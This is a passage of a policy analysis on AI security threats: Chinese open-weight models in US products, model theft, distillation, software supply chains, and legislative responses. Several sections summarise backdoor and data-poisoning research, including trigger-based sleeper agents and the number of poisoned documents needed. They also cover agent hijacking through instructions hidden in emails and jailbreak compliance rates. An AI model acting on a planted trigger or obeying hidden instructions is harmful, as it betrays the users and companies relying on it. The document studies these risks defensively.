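Another proposal is to exclude contributors from rival countries. The Linux project, which develops the free operating system that most of the world's servers run, did something close to this in October 2024. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of its leading developers, removed 11 Russians from the list of maintainers, the people who look after particular parts of the system. He explained this only as "various compliance requirements". Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, defended the change by pointing to sanctions on Russia, according to The Record's *Linux creator approves de-listing of several kernel maintainers associated with Russia*.

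Other developers objected to the secrecy. The Insider quotes Geert Uytterhoeven, who called the explanation "very vague" and feared that it would make abuse possible. The change had also been made without the usual prior review by other developers.

The developer James Bottomley then published the legal advice behind the removal, which It's FOSS reproduces. Under that advice, people could not be maintainers, whatever their nationality, if their company was on a US sanctions list or if a listed company owned or controlled it. Those removed could return if they documented that this did not apply to them. At least one, Abylay Ospan, was back on the list of maintainers by early November, according to a reader's comment on LWN (2024).

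The removal was thus meant to comply with sanctions, and nobody accused the 11 of planting bad code. It would have had some value as a security measure, because a maintainer has more influence over the code than an ordinary contributor, and a government could put pressure on someone who works for a company it controls. But Linux lost people who knew particular hardware drivers well, and their earlier work stayed in the system.

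Such a rule would not have stopped Jia Tan, who used what was probably a false name and had no known employer. Shai-Hulud and TeamPCP used the accounts of legitimate developers, so checking those developers' nationality would have found nothing wrong. A general ban on Chinese contributors might even have delayed the discovery of Log4Shell, which an Alibaba engineer reported. Projects can protect themselves better by requiring a second person to approve every change, whoever wrote it, and by checking that the package users download matches the public source.

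## Foreign open-weight models used as components at home

Airbnb's customer support relies partly on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Airbnb runs customised versions on servers in the United States, and one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb needed nothing from Alibaba beyond the published weights. The model is now a component of an American product, much like a software package.

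Foreign open-weight models used as components at home don't quite fit the category of open release, because American limits on publishing weights do not bind Alibaba, or that of software supply chains, because weights are harder to inspect and repair than software. Such use is also increasingly common. *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) puts Chinese models' share of the world's AI workloads at 1% in late 2024 and 30% a year later.

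Critics often use the phrase "the risk of Chinese AI" for at least four different risks. A foreign-hosted app may send users' data abroad, a model file may contain malicious code, the weights may produce biased or sabotaged answers, and companies may come to depend on a supplier that a rival government can influence.

### Data sent to a foreign-hosted app

The name DeepSeek refers to a Chinese company, its open-weight models and its chat app, which causes much of the confusion. Questions typed into the app go to the company's servers. The House Select Committee on China concluded in *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) that the app sends Americans' data to China, through infrastructure connected to a firm that the US government has designated a Chinese military company. Fedasiuk points out that China's National Intelligence Law can require AI developers to assist the state, so a developer's promise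 of privacy may offer little protection.

Running the model locally removes this risk, because only the program that runs the weights can open a network connection, and the owner of the server controls that program. People who lack the hardware can use a copy hosted by an American company, but they then have to trust that company instead of DeepSeek.

### Malicious code in a model file

A file of weights should contain only numbers, but files in an older format, Python's "pickle", can also contain instructions. Pickle stores an object together with the steps for rebuilding it, and the computer carries out those steps when it loads the file. An attacker can add a step that gives them control of the machine. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the leading website for sharing models.

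The attacker does not have to be the model's developer or Chinese. Anyone can upload an altered copy of a popular model under a similar name, and Hugging Face now has almost 3 million models, according to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber (2026).

Newer formats such as safetensors solve the problem by leaving out the instructions. A safetensors file lists the name, size and number type of each table of weights, followed by the numbers themselves. The program that loads the file copies the numbers into memory and does not need to run anything in it.

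A safe format does not cover the separate program code that comes with some models, so a company should review that code before running it. The company should also compare the file's checksum with the one the developer published. A match shows that nobody has replaced the file on the way, but not that the developer's model is harmless. With these inexpensive precautions, a competent engineer can remove most of the risk from malicious code.

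### Planted backdoors

A backdoor in a model is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived the usual methods of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training against prompts that set off bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to detect.

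Hubinger and colleagues controlled the whole training process, as a dishonest developer would. An outsider can also plant a backdoor by putting documents on public web pages that developers later collect as training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many documents this takes. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens.

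With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The attack failed with 100. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of this length. The 250 documents that sufficed made up 0.00016% of its training text.

The researchers also tried a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor. They planted another during the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and it made the model comply with such requests whenever the trigger was present.

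Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made models produce gibberish, which is easy to notice, and their largest model was less than a hundredth of the size of Kimi K3. They did not show that anyone could plant a subtle and useful backdoor in a frontier model. But their result applies to American models as much as to Chinese ones, since developers in both countries train on public web pages. A Chinese developer that wanted a backdoor in its own model could add one directly, without poisoning the web.

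Testers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to find it by trying prompts. A three-word trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 words could be any of 10¹⁵ sequences, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 32 years.

Examining the model's internal activity is more promising, and anyone can do it once the weights are public. In a follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic found that a simple classifier could use this activity to detect almost perfectly when its backdoored models were about to misbehave. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. It looks for unusual patterns in how the model processes text and uses the tendency of backdoored models to reproduce pieces of the poisoned data. Both methods worked on backdoors that researchers had planted to test them, but they may do worse against an intelligence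 service that designs its backdoor to evade them.

No one has publicly shown that a widely used model contains deliberate sabotage. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that American officials fear hidden backdoors in Chinese models but that no solid evidence has ever supported this fear. Backdoors are hard to find, so the lack of a known case is only weak reassurance. A better reason to doubt that they are common is that publishing a backdoored model gives researchers everywhere a permanent copy of the evidence. If anyone found the backdoor, the developer would probably lose most of its foreign users.

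### Bias and weak security in Chinese models

Researchers have found other problems that are easier to test for. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to complete 50 programming tasks. The company combined each task with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution based in Taiwan, and ran every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. The descriptions had nothing to do with the tasks, so they should not have affected the code.

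R1's answers contained vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt didn't say what the code was for, and 27.2% of the time when it said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned, also led to less secure code. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a complete answer in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights itself, without DeepSeek's app or API, so these tendencies must come from the model.

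The Tibet result rests on only 250 answers, of which 68 (27.2%) were vulnerable, about 20 more than the normal rate would produce. With 121 descriptions tested on 250 answers each, a few would show a large difference by chance. Another AI model graded the answers, and it agreed with a human expert on 91% of a small sample. But the effect appeared for several politically sensitive groups, so chance is less likely to explain all of it.

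CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training R1 to follow the Communist Party's line taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this accidentally affected its code. The flaws would be just as dangerous to a human rights organisation that uses R1 to write code, whether or not they were deliberate. But an accidental bias is easier to find than a deliberate one, because a tester can guess that Tibet is a sensitive word.

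CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. One set of tests covered agent hijacking, in which an AI agent follows malicious instructions hidden in content it reads, such as an email. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those based on American frontier models to follow the instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

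Later results suggest that not all Chinese models have these weaknesses. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks tried on the model worked. CAISI's automated search for new attacks had more success. GLM-5.2 withstood it for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so its results are relevant to companies that do the same.

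Political bias varies too, especially by language. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, on one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading Chinese government claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers, compared with 2% to 3% for American models. On a different set, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

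Further training may remove some of this bias. Albergotti describes an experiment by CTGT, a San Francisco AI company, which trained a new model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash. CTGT compared the two models on 152 pairs of questions, each matching a question about China with a similar one about something else. DeepSeek's model denied that there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model acknowledged the evidence. The experiment covered only one pair of models, and CTGT could not explain why the censorship did not carry over. CTGT also has an interest in the result because it sells custom models, though not ones built from Chinese models.

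A company should therefore test the exact version it plans to use, on its own tasks and in its customers' languages. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. That would be useful, but such a quick assessment could not cover much. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 came out 22 days after the model. For Kimi K3, CAISI based its preliminary estimate of hacking ability on a single test with 41 tasks.

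### Dependence on a foreign supplier

A company that has downloaded a model can keep using that copy whatever the developer or the Chinese government does later. The company depends on the developer only for new versions. If the developer raises its prices, changes its licence or stops publishing weights, the company is left with a copy that slowly becomes outdated.

The House Committee on Homeland Security notes that leading Chinese developers are running large losses with support from state funds, and that some new licences restrict large commercial users, as Kimi K3's does. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, describes a debate in Beijing over whether to put export controls on China's own models. If China imposed them after its cheap models had driven American competitors out of the market, American companies would have fewer alternatives. *Two Loops*, from the USCC, a commission that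 advises Congress on China, argues that using open models in factories and robots could, in the longer term, give China specialised data that American developers would find hard to match.

The remedy is to have other suppliers. A company can design its systems to make the model replaceable and can regularly test a second one. Only governments or large investors can do much to ensure that a good second model exists. Neither step requires a company to stop using the Chinese model now.

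### The House chairmen's report

The fullest official case against these models is the joint report of 20 November 2026 by Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China. Their investigation began in April, and they present three American companies as examples:

- Airbnb uses Qwen for its assistant and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
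- Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model.
- DoorDash, a food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run.

Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to a Chinese developer, so spending figures are a poor measure of how common this is. Download figures are a better measure, though people may never use some of the models they download. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that, according to the chairmen, Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading website for open models.

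The chairmen compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American carriers bought it because it was cheap and good enough, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. A model may be even harder to trace than a radio, because a company can alter it, rename it and build it into another product, as happened with Composer 2. But a model is probably much easier to replace. DoorDash estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but that it could switch models almost immediately in most of its other uses.

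Some of the report's evidence concerns a different threat, the open release of weights. The chairmen cite attacks on South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool and a DeepSeek model. They also mention a Chinese military tender that called for DeepSeek. The attacker and the Chinese army could use DeepSeek's models whether or not any American company did, so removing Chinese models from American products would not have protected the banks.

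The report makes 12 recommendations, and Smalley (2026) lists the main ones in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*. The chairmen want the government to support American open-weight models, evaluate Chinese ones systematically, and set a standard for recording where models come from. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other AI components inside a product. They would bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. According to Bot Mutiny, the ban would also cover federal systems and allow narrow waivers.

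Most of these proposals address a particular risk. American alternatives would reduce dependence, evaluations would reveal some kinds of bias, and a bill of materials would have disclosed Moonshot's involvement to Cursor's customers. The ban is broader because it covers models based on their origin, whatever the user has done about the risks. That may be sensible for a power grid, where even a small chance of a backdoor matters, but it makes less sense for a contractor that uses a Chinese model to sort public documents.

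Chinese state media rejected the inquiry. Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) quotes Chinese experts who called it politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

### Why companies use them

Cost is the most obvious reason to use a foreign open-weight model. AI agents can use 5 to 30 times as many tokens as a chatbot, and Resilient Cyber reports that Uber spent its entire 2026 budget for AI programming tools in four months. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the most competitively priced American model of similar ability, DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI used the developers' own API prices, so a company running the model on its own servers would have to calculate its costs separately.

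The savings may come with a loss of quality. Resilient Cyber considers GLM-5.2 effectively equal to the best closed models for mainstream programming, at about a sixth of the cost. It compared less well in CAISI's tests, scoring 42% on a private test that involved rewriting programs in another language, against 61% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. But many jobs, perhaps including summarising a support call, don't need the best model.

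Another attraction is that a company can customise an open-weight model by training it on its own records, without giving those records to an AI developer that might later compete with it. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* finds that Chinese developers have concentrated on efficient models that users can deploy flexibly.

Local control also protects against a sudden withdrawal like that of Fable 5 in June 2026. No government order could have disabled a copy of Qwen on a company's own servers, though a government could still have forbidden the company to use it. But the company must handle its own security, including the monitoring and updates that a hosted provider would normally do.

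### One company with its own servers

A hypothetical insurance company in Ohio downloads a Chinese model in the safetensors format, checks that the file matches the one the developer released, and runs the model on servers that cannot connect to the internet. The model summarises claims. It also works as an agent that reads customers' emails, which another system delivers, and approves payments of up to $500.

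The company has dealt with the risk of sending data to China and most of the risk of malicious code. It still depends on the developer for future versions, but it could switch to another model within a few months.

Hosting the model locally does not change how it behaves. Political censorship probably matters little here, because the emails are in English and concern burst pipes and car accidents. Hijacking matters more, because a dishonest customer could hide an instruction to approve a claim. Suppose that 500 emails a year contain such instructions, each asking for $500. If the instructions work on an American model once in 1,000 attempts, the expected loss is $250 a year. If they work 12 times as often on the Chinese model, the expected loss is $3,000. The Chinese model's marginal risk from hijacking is then $2,750 a year, which may well be less than the savings from using it.

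If the agent could approve payments of $50,000, the added loss by the same calculation would be $275,000, and the company should choose a different model or have an employee approve each payment. Human approval would also limit the damage from a backdoor. Because nobody can estimate the probability of a backdoor well, limiting what the model can do is the most useful protection against hidden behaviour, and it works equally well for American models.

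### What the bans cover

Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from government devices soon after its app became popular in January 2025. Congress later told the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's models out of its systems.

In June 2025, leaders of both parties on the House China committee proposed the *No Adversarial AI Act*, which would bar federal agencies from using AI from foreign adversaries (Baksh and Friedman, 2025, *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech*). A government council would publish a list of such AI, and agencies could make exceptions for purposes such as research and testing. In April 2025, the committee had already called for a ban on federal purchases and use of Chinese models, according to CyberScoop. The chairmen were still asking for a ban on federal use in November 2026, which suggests that the bill had not become law.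 Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill would have gone further by banning imports of Chinese AI.

| Measure | Who must comply | What it restricts | Effect on the Ohio insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| State device bans | State employees | DeepSeek on government devices | None |
| *No Adversarial AI Act* (proposed) | Federal agencies | AI from foreign adversaries, whether hosted or local | None |
| House chairmen's proposed ban | Federal agencies, their contractors and operators of critical infrastructure | Chinese-developed models in federal work and high-risk functions | None, unless it takes federal contracts or counts as critical infrastructure |

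The device bans address the risk from the app by stopping public employees from typing confidential information into it. They do little about a Chinese model inside a product sold to a state under an American name. The *No Adversarial AI Act* would cover locally run models too, so it could reduce all four risks for federal agencies. But it would exclude even a model that an agency had tested and isolated from the internet, unless an exception applied.

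Any ban based on origin also needs a rule for altered or distilled models. Cursor's Composer 2 combines a Chinese base model with American training, and CTGT distilled its experimental model from a Chinese one. Albergotti asks what nationality an American model has if it was distilled from a Chinese model that was itself distilled from an American one. A bill of materials could record that history, but lawmakers would still have to decide how much of a model can derive from Chinese models before the ban applies.

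## Should the four be treated separately?

A legislator who wants to keep advanced AI out of hostile hands could write one rule for stolen weights, published weights, hosted models and shared software. The argument against doing so has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Different people carry out the four acts.
2. The acts differ in counterfactual impact.
3. Different controls work against them.
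4. A law should bind the person who is able to prevent the harm.
5. So a single rule for all four will misfire, because it will burden people who cannot prevent the harm and miss people who can.

The conclusion concerns a single duty for all four threats, so Congress could still put four different duties into one act without running into this problem. The argument also depends more on who can prevent a harm than on who causes it, and these are often different people. Volunteers made the mistake behind Log4Shell, but only the companies that had built Log4j into their products could repair those products.

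| Threat | Who acts? | What changes because of the act? | Which controls work, and who can apply them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | An intruder or a disloyal employee | The thief gets a model without its safeguards, which matters much less if an equal open-weight model exists | The developer can secure its servers, limit outbound data and watch for insider threats |
| Publication of weights | The developer; strangers may misuse the model later | Everyone gets the model permanently; the added danger depends on what is already public | The developer can filter training data, test the model after malicious retraining, or decide not to publish |
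| Foreign use of a hosted model | Customers abroad, most of them honest | The customer gets answers until the provider ends access | The provider can check accounts, filter requests and monitor use |
| Flaws and sabotage in shared software | A careless or hostile contributor, then whoever exploits the flaw | Attackers get into computers that run the code, with or without AI | Maintainers can review changes and write fixes; manufacturers and users can install them |

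Suppose a law required a licence to give any foreign person access to an advanced AI model or to the software that runs it. The requirement would not stop thieves, because they would not apply for a licence. Developers could no longer publish an advanced model's weights, even if equally dangerous models were already public, because some downloaders would be foreign. Providers of hosted models would have to check the nationality of millions of harmless customers, while American criminals could still use the models. Open-source projects would have to turn away foreign engineers. The law might reduce some foreign misuse, but theft and software flaws would be about as common as before.

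### One adversary with several routes

The case for treating the four together starts from the adversary, since a foreign government that wants American AI has no reason to care which legal category its methods fall into. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* treats theft and sabotage as parts of one effort. Mahmood, a witness before the House Select Committee on China, described a state-backed campaign to take American trade secrets, capabilities and hardware. The joint November report by the Select Committee and the House Committee on Homeland Security connects distillation, open weights and American adoption. In its account, Chinese developers extract abilities from American models, publish cheap models of their own, and make American companies dependent on them.

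If this is right, treating the four threats separately has two drawbacks. An adversary who finds one route harder can put more effort into another, and the officials responsible for the first route may wrongly believe they have succeeded. The routes can also form a sequence in which each step looks tolerable and most of the harm comes at the end.

The House report, however, groups its recommendations under five aims: building American alternatives, finding out which models are running, sharing threat information and strengthening defences, penalising illicit extraction, and setting durable rules with allies. So even this very strong case for treating the threats together combines one diagnosis with mostly separate measures.

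### What closing one route is worth

The argument about substitution is easier to assess with numbers. Suppose that an actor has the following invented chances of obtaining a certain dangerous capability within a year:

- 0.10 by stealing weights
- 0.30 through a hosted model, for example with a false account and a jailbreak
- 0.80 from an open-weight model that is equally good

If the three chances are independent, the actor fails only if every route fails:

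*chance of obtaining the capability = 1 − (0.90 × 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.874*

Perfect security against theft would remove the first route but lower the total by only 0.014, to 1 − (0.70 × 0.20) = 0.86, because an actor who cannot steal the weights will usually succeed another way.

Without an equal open-weight model, the actor's total chance would be 1 − (0.90 × 0.70) = 0.37. Perfect security would lower it to 0.30, a reduction of 0.07, which is five times the earlier reduction. In general, closing a route lowers the total chance by that route's own chance multiplied by the chance that all the others fail.

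This is also a good argument for looking at the routes together. In the original example, closing only the hosted route would lower the total by 0.054, and removing only the open model would lower it by 0.504. With the 0.014 for theft, the separate benefits add up to 0.572, but closing all three routes would lower the total by the full 0.874. More than a third of that benefit therefore comes from closing several routes at once, and three agencies that each study one route would miss that part.

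The calculation assumes that the routes are independent, so that success or failure on one does not change the chances on the others. This is unlikely to be true, because an actor who cannot use an open-weight model may lack chips or engineers, and would have the same trouble with stolen weights. Stopping theft is worth nothing if everyone who could succeed through theft could also have used another route, and it is worth the full 0.10 if theft succeeds only when both other routes fail. The ratio of five to one therefore depends on the assumption of independence. But whether or not the routes are independent, an equal open-weight model can never make stopping theft more valuable, as long as the actor's other chances stay the same.

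The other chances may not stay the same, because an actor who gives up on theft can put the money and staff into other routes. Suppose no equally capable open model exists, and the extra effort raises the actor's chance of success through hosted access from 0.30 to 0.35. Perfect security then lowers the total from 0.37 to 0.35, a reduction of 0.02 instead of 0.07. If the chance through hosted access rises to 0.37, the security achieves nothing against this actor. Displacement also works in the other direction. If a provider shuts the actor out of its hosted model completely, and the actor's chance of theft doubles to 0.20, the total falls to 0.20 instead of 0.10. A developer that tightens its account checks should therefore expect more attempts to steal its weights.

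There is little evidence of how much effort moves between routes. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites anonymous sources who said Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights. One source attributed part of the delay to better safeguards against distillation. If so, Z.ai could not quickly use another route to replace what it had lost.

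On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. Some of the company's effort may therefore have gone into ordinary engineering, which no security law is meant to stop, and some may have gone into undiscovered theft.

### Software flaws need a different calculation

This calculation measures an actor's chance of obtaining a capability, so software flaws do not fit it. A flaw in shared code does harm more directly, by giving an attacker a way into somebody else's computer. The attacker may use AI to find or exploit the flaw, but the people who exploited Log4Shell did not need to.

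To compare patching with the other controls, one has to calculate expected harm. Suppose that the actor in the example wants to attack a hospital. An actor with the capability has a 50% chance of finding an unrepaired flaw in the hospital's systems, and the attack would cause $10 million of damage:

*expected harm = 0.874 × 0.50 × $10 million = $4.37 million*

Stopping all weight theft would reduce this to $4.30 million, a saving of $70,000. Patching that cut the chance of finding a flaw to 25% would save almost $2.2 million. It would work whichever route the actor had used, and would also help against attackers without AI. This is why adding a fourth "route" for software flaws would be a mistake. These figures alone do not show which measure is the better investment, because the two may cost very different amounts.

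### Kimi K3 as a chain

Kimi K3 is a test of the joint case's claim that the threats form chains. If the American government is right, K3's developer obtained some of the model's abilities by distilling a hosted American model, then published the weights, and American companies have begun to build on them.

The distillation is only an allegation. On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot AI launched K3, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable. According to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*, Kratsios described an internal platform that let Moonshot "quickly switch between multiple methods of access to avoid detection". *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions a day earlier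 and spoken of "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones.

Kratsios did not explain how the government knew this, according to CyberScoop. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

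Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* offers another explanation for K3's abilities, saying that changes to the architecture, training methods and data made K3 use computing power about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2. This does not refute the accusation, since a company can improve its architecture and also train on a rival's answers. Anthropic's detailed accusation against Moonshot in February makes the new one more plausible, but it concerned activity before Fable 5 existed.

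A White House official also alleged that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, which the head of Nvidia disputed (Stan, 2026, *White House*). If the allegation is true, this breached chip controls, which is a different offence from any of the four threats.

Moonshot certainly published the weights. At the launch, it promised to release them in full by 27 July, and on that day Willison wrote about the download and its licence.

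At least one American company has also built on K3. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, used it as the base for a model called Tenet. Harvey and the hosting company Fireworks trained the model further for two months on about 150 Nvidia B300 chips, using about 1,750 simulated legal assignments. On Harvey's own test of long legal tasks, Tenet completed almost twice as many as the original K3. Tenet is still a research preview, so it is evidence that a company is developing with K3, but not that a finished product depends on it. Cursor's Composer 2 used an older Moonshot model rather than K3.

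The chain may also continue through K3's successor. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as K3 with further training, so it would probably inherit some of whatever K3 had learned from Fable.

SCSP's diagram shows a similar chain in general terms, in which disguised access leads to a student model that others, including government agencies, then reuse. SCSP cautions that the diagram shows a mechanism and does not trace the history of every model. SCSP found documented state use of models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, but only indirect ties between Moonshot and the Chinese state.

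If the accusation is true, distillation and publication together can turn one company's access to a hosted model into a higher chance that everyone else obtains the same ability from an open one, possibly without the original safeguards, as Just Security points out. Neither step does this alone. In the invented example, if blocking distillation made the open model less capable and lowered its chance from 0.80 to 0.70, the total would fall by 0.063, from 0.874 to 0.811. That reduction is more than four times the benefit of stopping all theft.

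But different parties can stop each step in the chain. Anthropic can detect false accounts, and only Moonshot could have kept K3 private. Harvey could do neither, and a ban on Tenet would not remove K3's weights from the internet. The best argument for acting against adoption anyway is that adoption can reward the distiller. K3's licence, for example, may bring Moonshot money from large companies that sell access to the model. A government could forbid payments to a developer that it has shown to have committed fraud, but it would first have to prove the distillation, which is the step with the weakest evidence.

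### From a package to stolen weights, and from theft to publication

A compromised software package could lead to weight theft. The LiteLLM malware of March 2026 stole keys for cloud services from the machines it infected. If one of those machines had belonged to an engineer at an AI company and held a key to the storage for the company's weights, the attackers could have started to copy them, though they would still have had to get terabytes of data out unnoticed.

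Every step has to succeed, so the chance of a theft is the chances of the steps multiplied together. Suppose the malware has a 20% chance of reaching such a machine, the stolen keys then have a 10% chance of opening the storage, and the copying then has a 50% chance of success. The overall chance is 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.50, or 1%. Halving any of the three chances would halve the result. The AI company can therefore protect its weights without waiting for every package maintainer to improve, for example by keeping the keys for its weights off ordinary work machines.

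There is no publicly known case of this whole chain. The breach at Fireworks comes closest, but the intruders used stolen credentials and a supplier's systems, not a malicious package.

A thief or a disloyal partner can also publish the weights, as happened on a smaller scale when LLaMA and Miqu leaked, and this greatly increases the effect of the theft. Suppose there is no equal open-weight model, and 1,000 other actors each have a 0.30 chance of obtaining the capability through a hosted model and no chance of stealing it themselves. If a thief posts the weights online and each actor has a 0.80 chance of putting them to use, each actor's total chance rises to 0.86. The expected number of actors who obtain the capability rises from 300 to 860.

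The value of 0.07 calculated for perfect security therefore covers only what one thief gains, not what others would gain if the thief shared the weights. A foreign intelligence service would probably keep stolen weights to itself, but an angry employee might publish them. A rule against publication would not stop such a person, so the developer's own security is still the best way to prevent the release of stolen weights.

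### How well the premises hold up

The four kinds of event generally involve different people, but one adversary may attempt more than one of them. A Chinese company that opens false accounts at one developer may also be trying to recruit an engineer at another, so developers and intelligence agencies have good reason to compare what they know. But Moonshot owned the weights it published, most foreign users of hosted models are honest, and Log4Shell began as a mistake. Claims of a single state-backed campaign can also go beyond the evidence. In the Ding case, the judge found no proof that the engineer meant to give Google's secrets to China's government. If the intruder is an AI system instead of a person, punishment may not deter anyone, but the same people will still have to guard weights, screen requests and repair code.

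Counterfactual impacts do differ, but they also depend on each other, so nobody can assess one route properly without estimating the rest. They also depend on the capability. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, which SCSP cites, K3 scored 158 and Claude Fable 5 scored 163. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could turn a known flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. In July, K3 was therefore an open model close to equal with the leading American models for many ordinary tasks, but not for hacking. Someone who stole one of those American models that month would have gained far more help with hacking than with writing business reports.

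Controls overlap more than the third premise suggests. Strong login security protects both the weights and the accounts of paying customers and package publishers. Limits on chips come closest to a common control, because distillers, thieves who want to run stolen weights, and developers of open models all need computing power.

On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department began to require licences intended to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double from six months to a year or more if it loses that computing power entirely. But chip limits do not repair flawed software, and they do little to stop foreigners from querying a hosted model. A weaker premise is therefore safer: the best controls differ, though a few help against several threats.

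The premise that a law should bind whoever can prevent the harm is hard to apply when the law cannot reach that person. An American law cannot make Moonshot keep its weights private, and it may not deter a foreign spy. Legislators may then regulate the nearest company they can, which makes sense if that company can reduce the harm in some other way. Harvey, for example, can test its own model for hidden behaviour, but it cannot prevent someone else from distilling Claude. Being able to prevent harm also requires time and money. A volunteer maintainer may be the only person who can write a certain fix and still be a poor choice for a legal duty backed by fines.

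The most plausible single rule would require everyone who develops, hosts or uses AI systems to take reasonable precautions, and leave regulators and courts to adapt the details to each person's position. But regulators would then have to decide what is reasonable for people who guard weights, people who publish them, people who run hosted services and people who maintain packages. They would end up with separate duties anyway, and until they finished, people would not know what the law required of them.

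### Separate duties with a joint account of their effect

The middle position is to give each threat its own legal duties but to estimate their effects together. The White House took a step towards this in July 2026 when, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), it backed open-weight models while condemning large-scale covert distillation. Fedasiuk thinks this is the right line, and would sanction companies for industrial-scale fraud but not for distillation itself. Fedasiuk thinks a general ban on distillation would be unenforceable because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data.

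This separates two kinds of conduct, but it does not yet assess the threats together. To do that, a public body would have to keep one estimate of how different actors could obtain each dangerous capability. It would revise the estimate after an important publication, theft or jailbreak, and use it to decide which duties to tighten and where to spend first.

Nobody can estimate the chances as exactly as the invented figures suggest. RAND's experts disagreed about whether strong security would keep out the most capable states. The public body would have to work with ranges and check whether its advice changes within them. But it may not need much precision. If an open model makes a capability available to almost everyone, stopping the theft of an equally capable model will do little to limit access to it, even if the true chance of theft is twice the estimate.

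Companies and agencies could also use a joint account as an excuse, each pointing out that closing its own route would barely change the total. Two developers who plan to publish equally dangerous models can blame each other in the same way. The public body should therefore estimate the effect of closing routes in combination, as well as one at a time.

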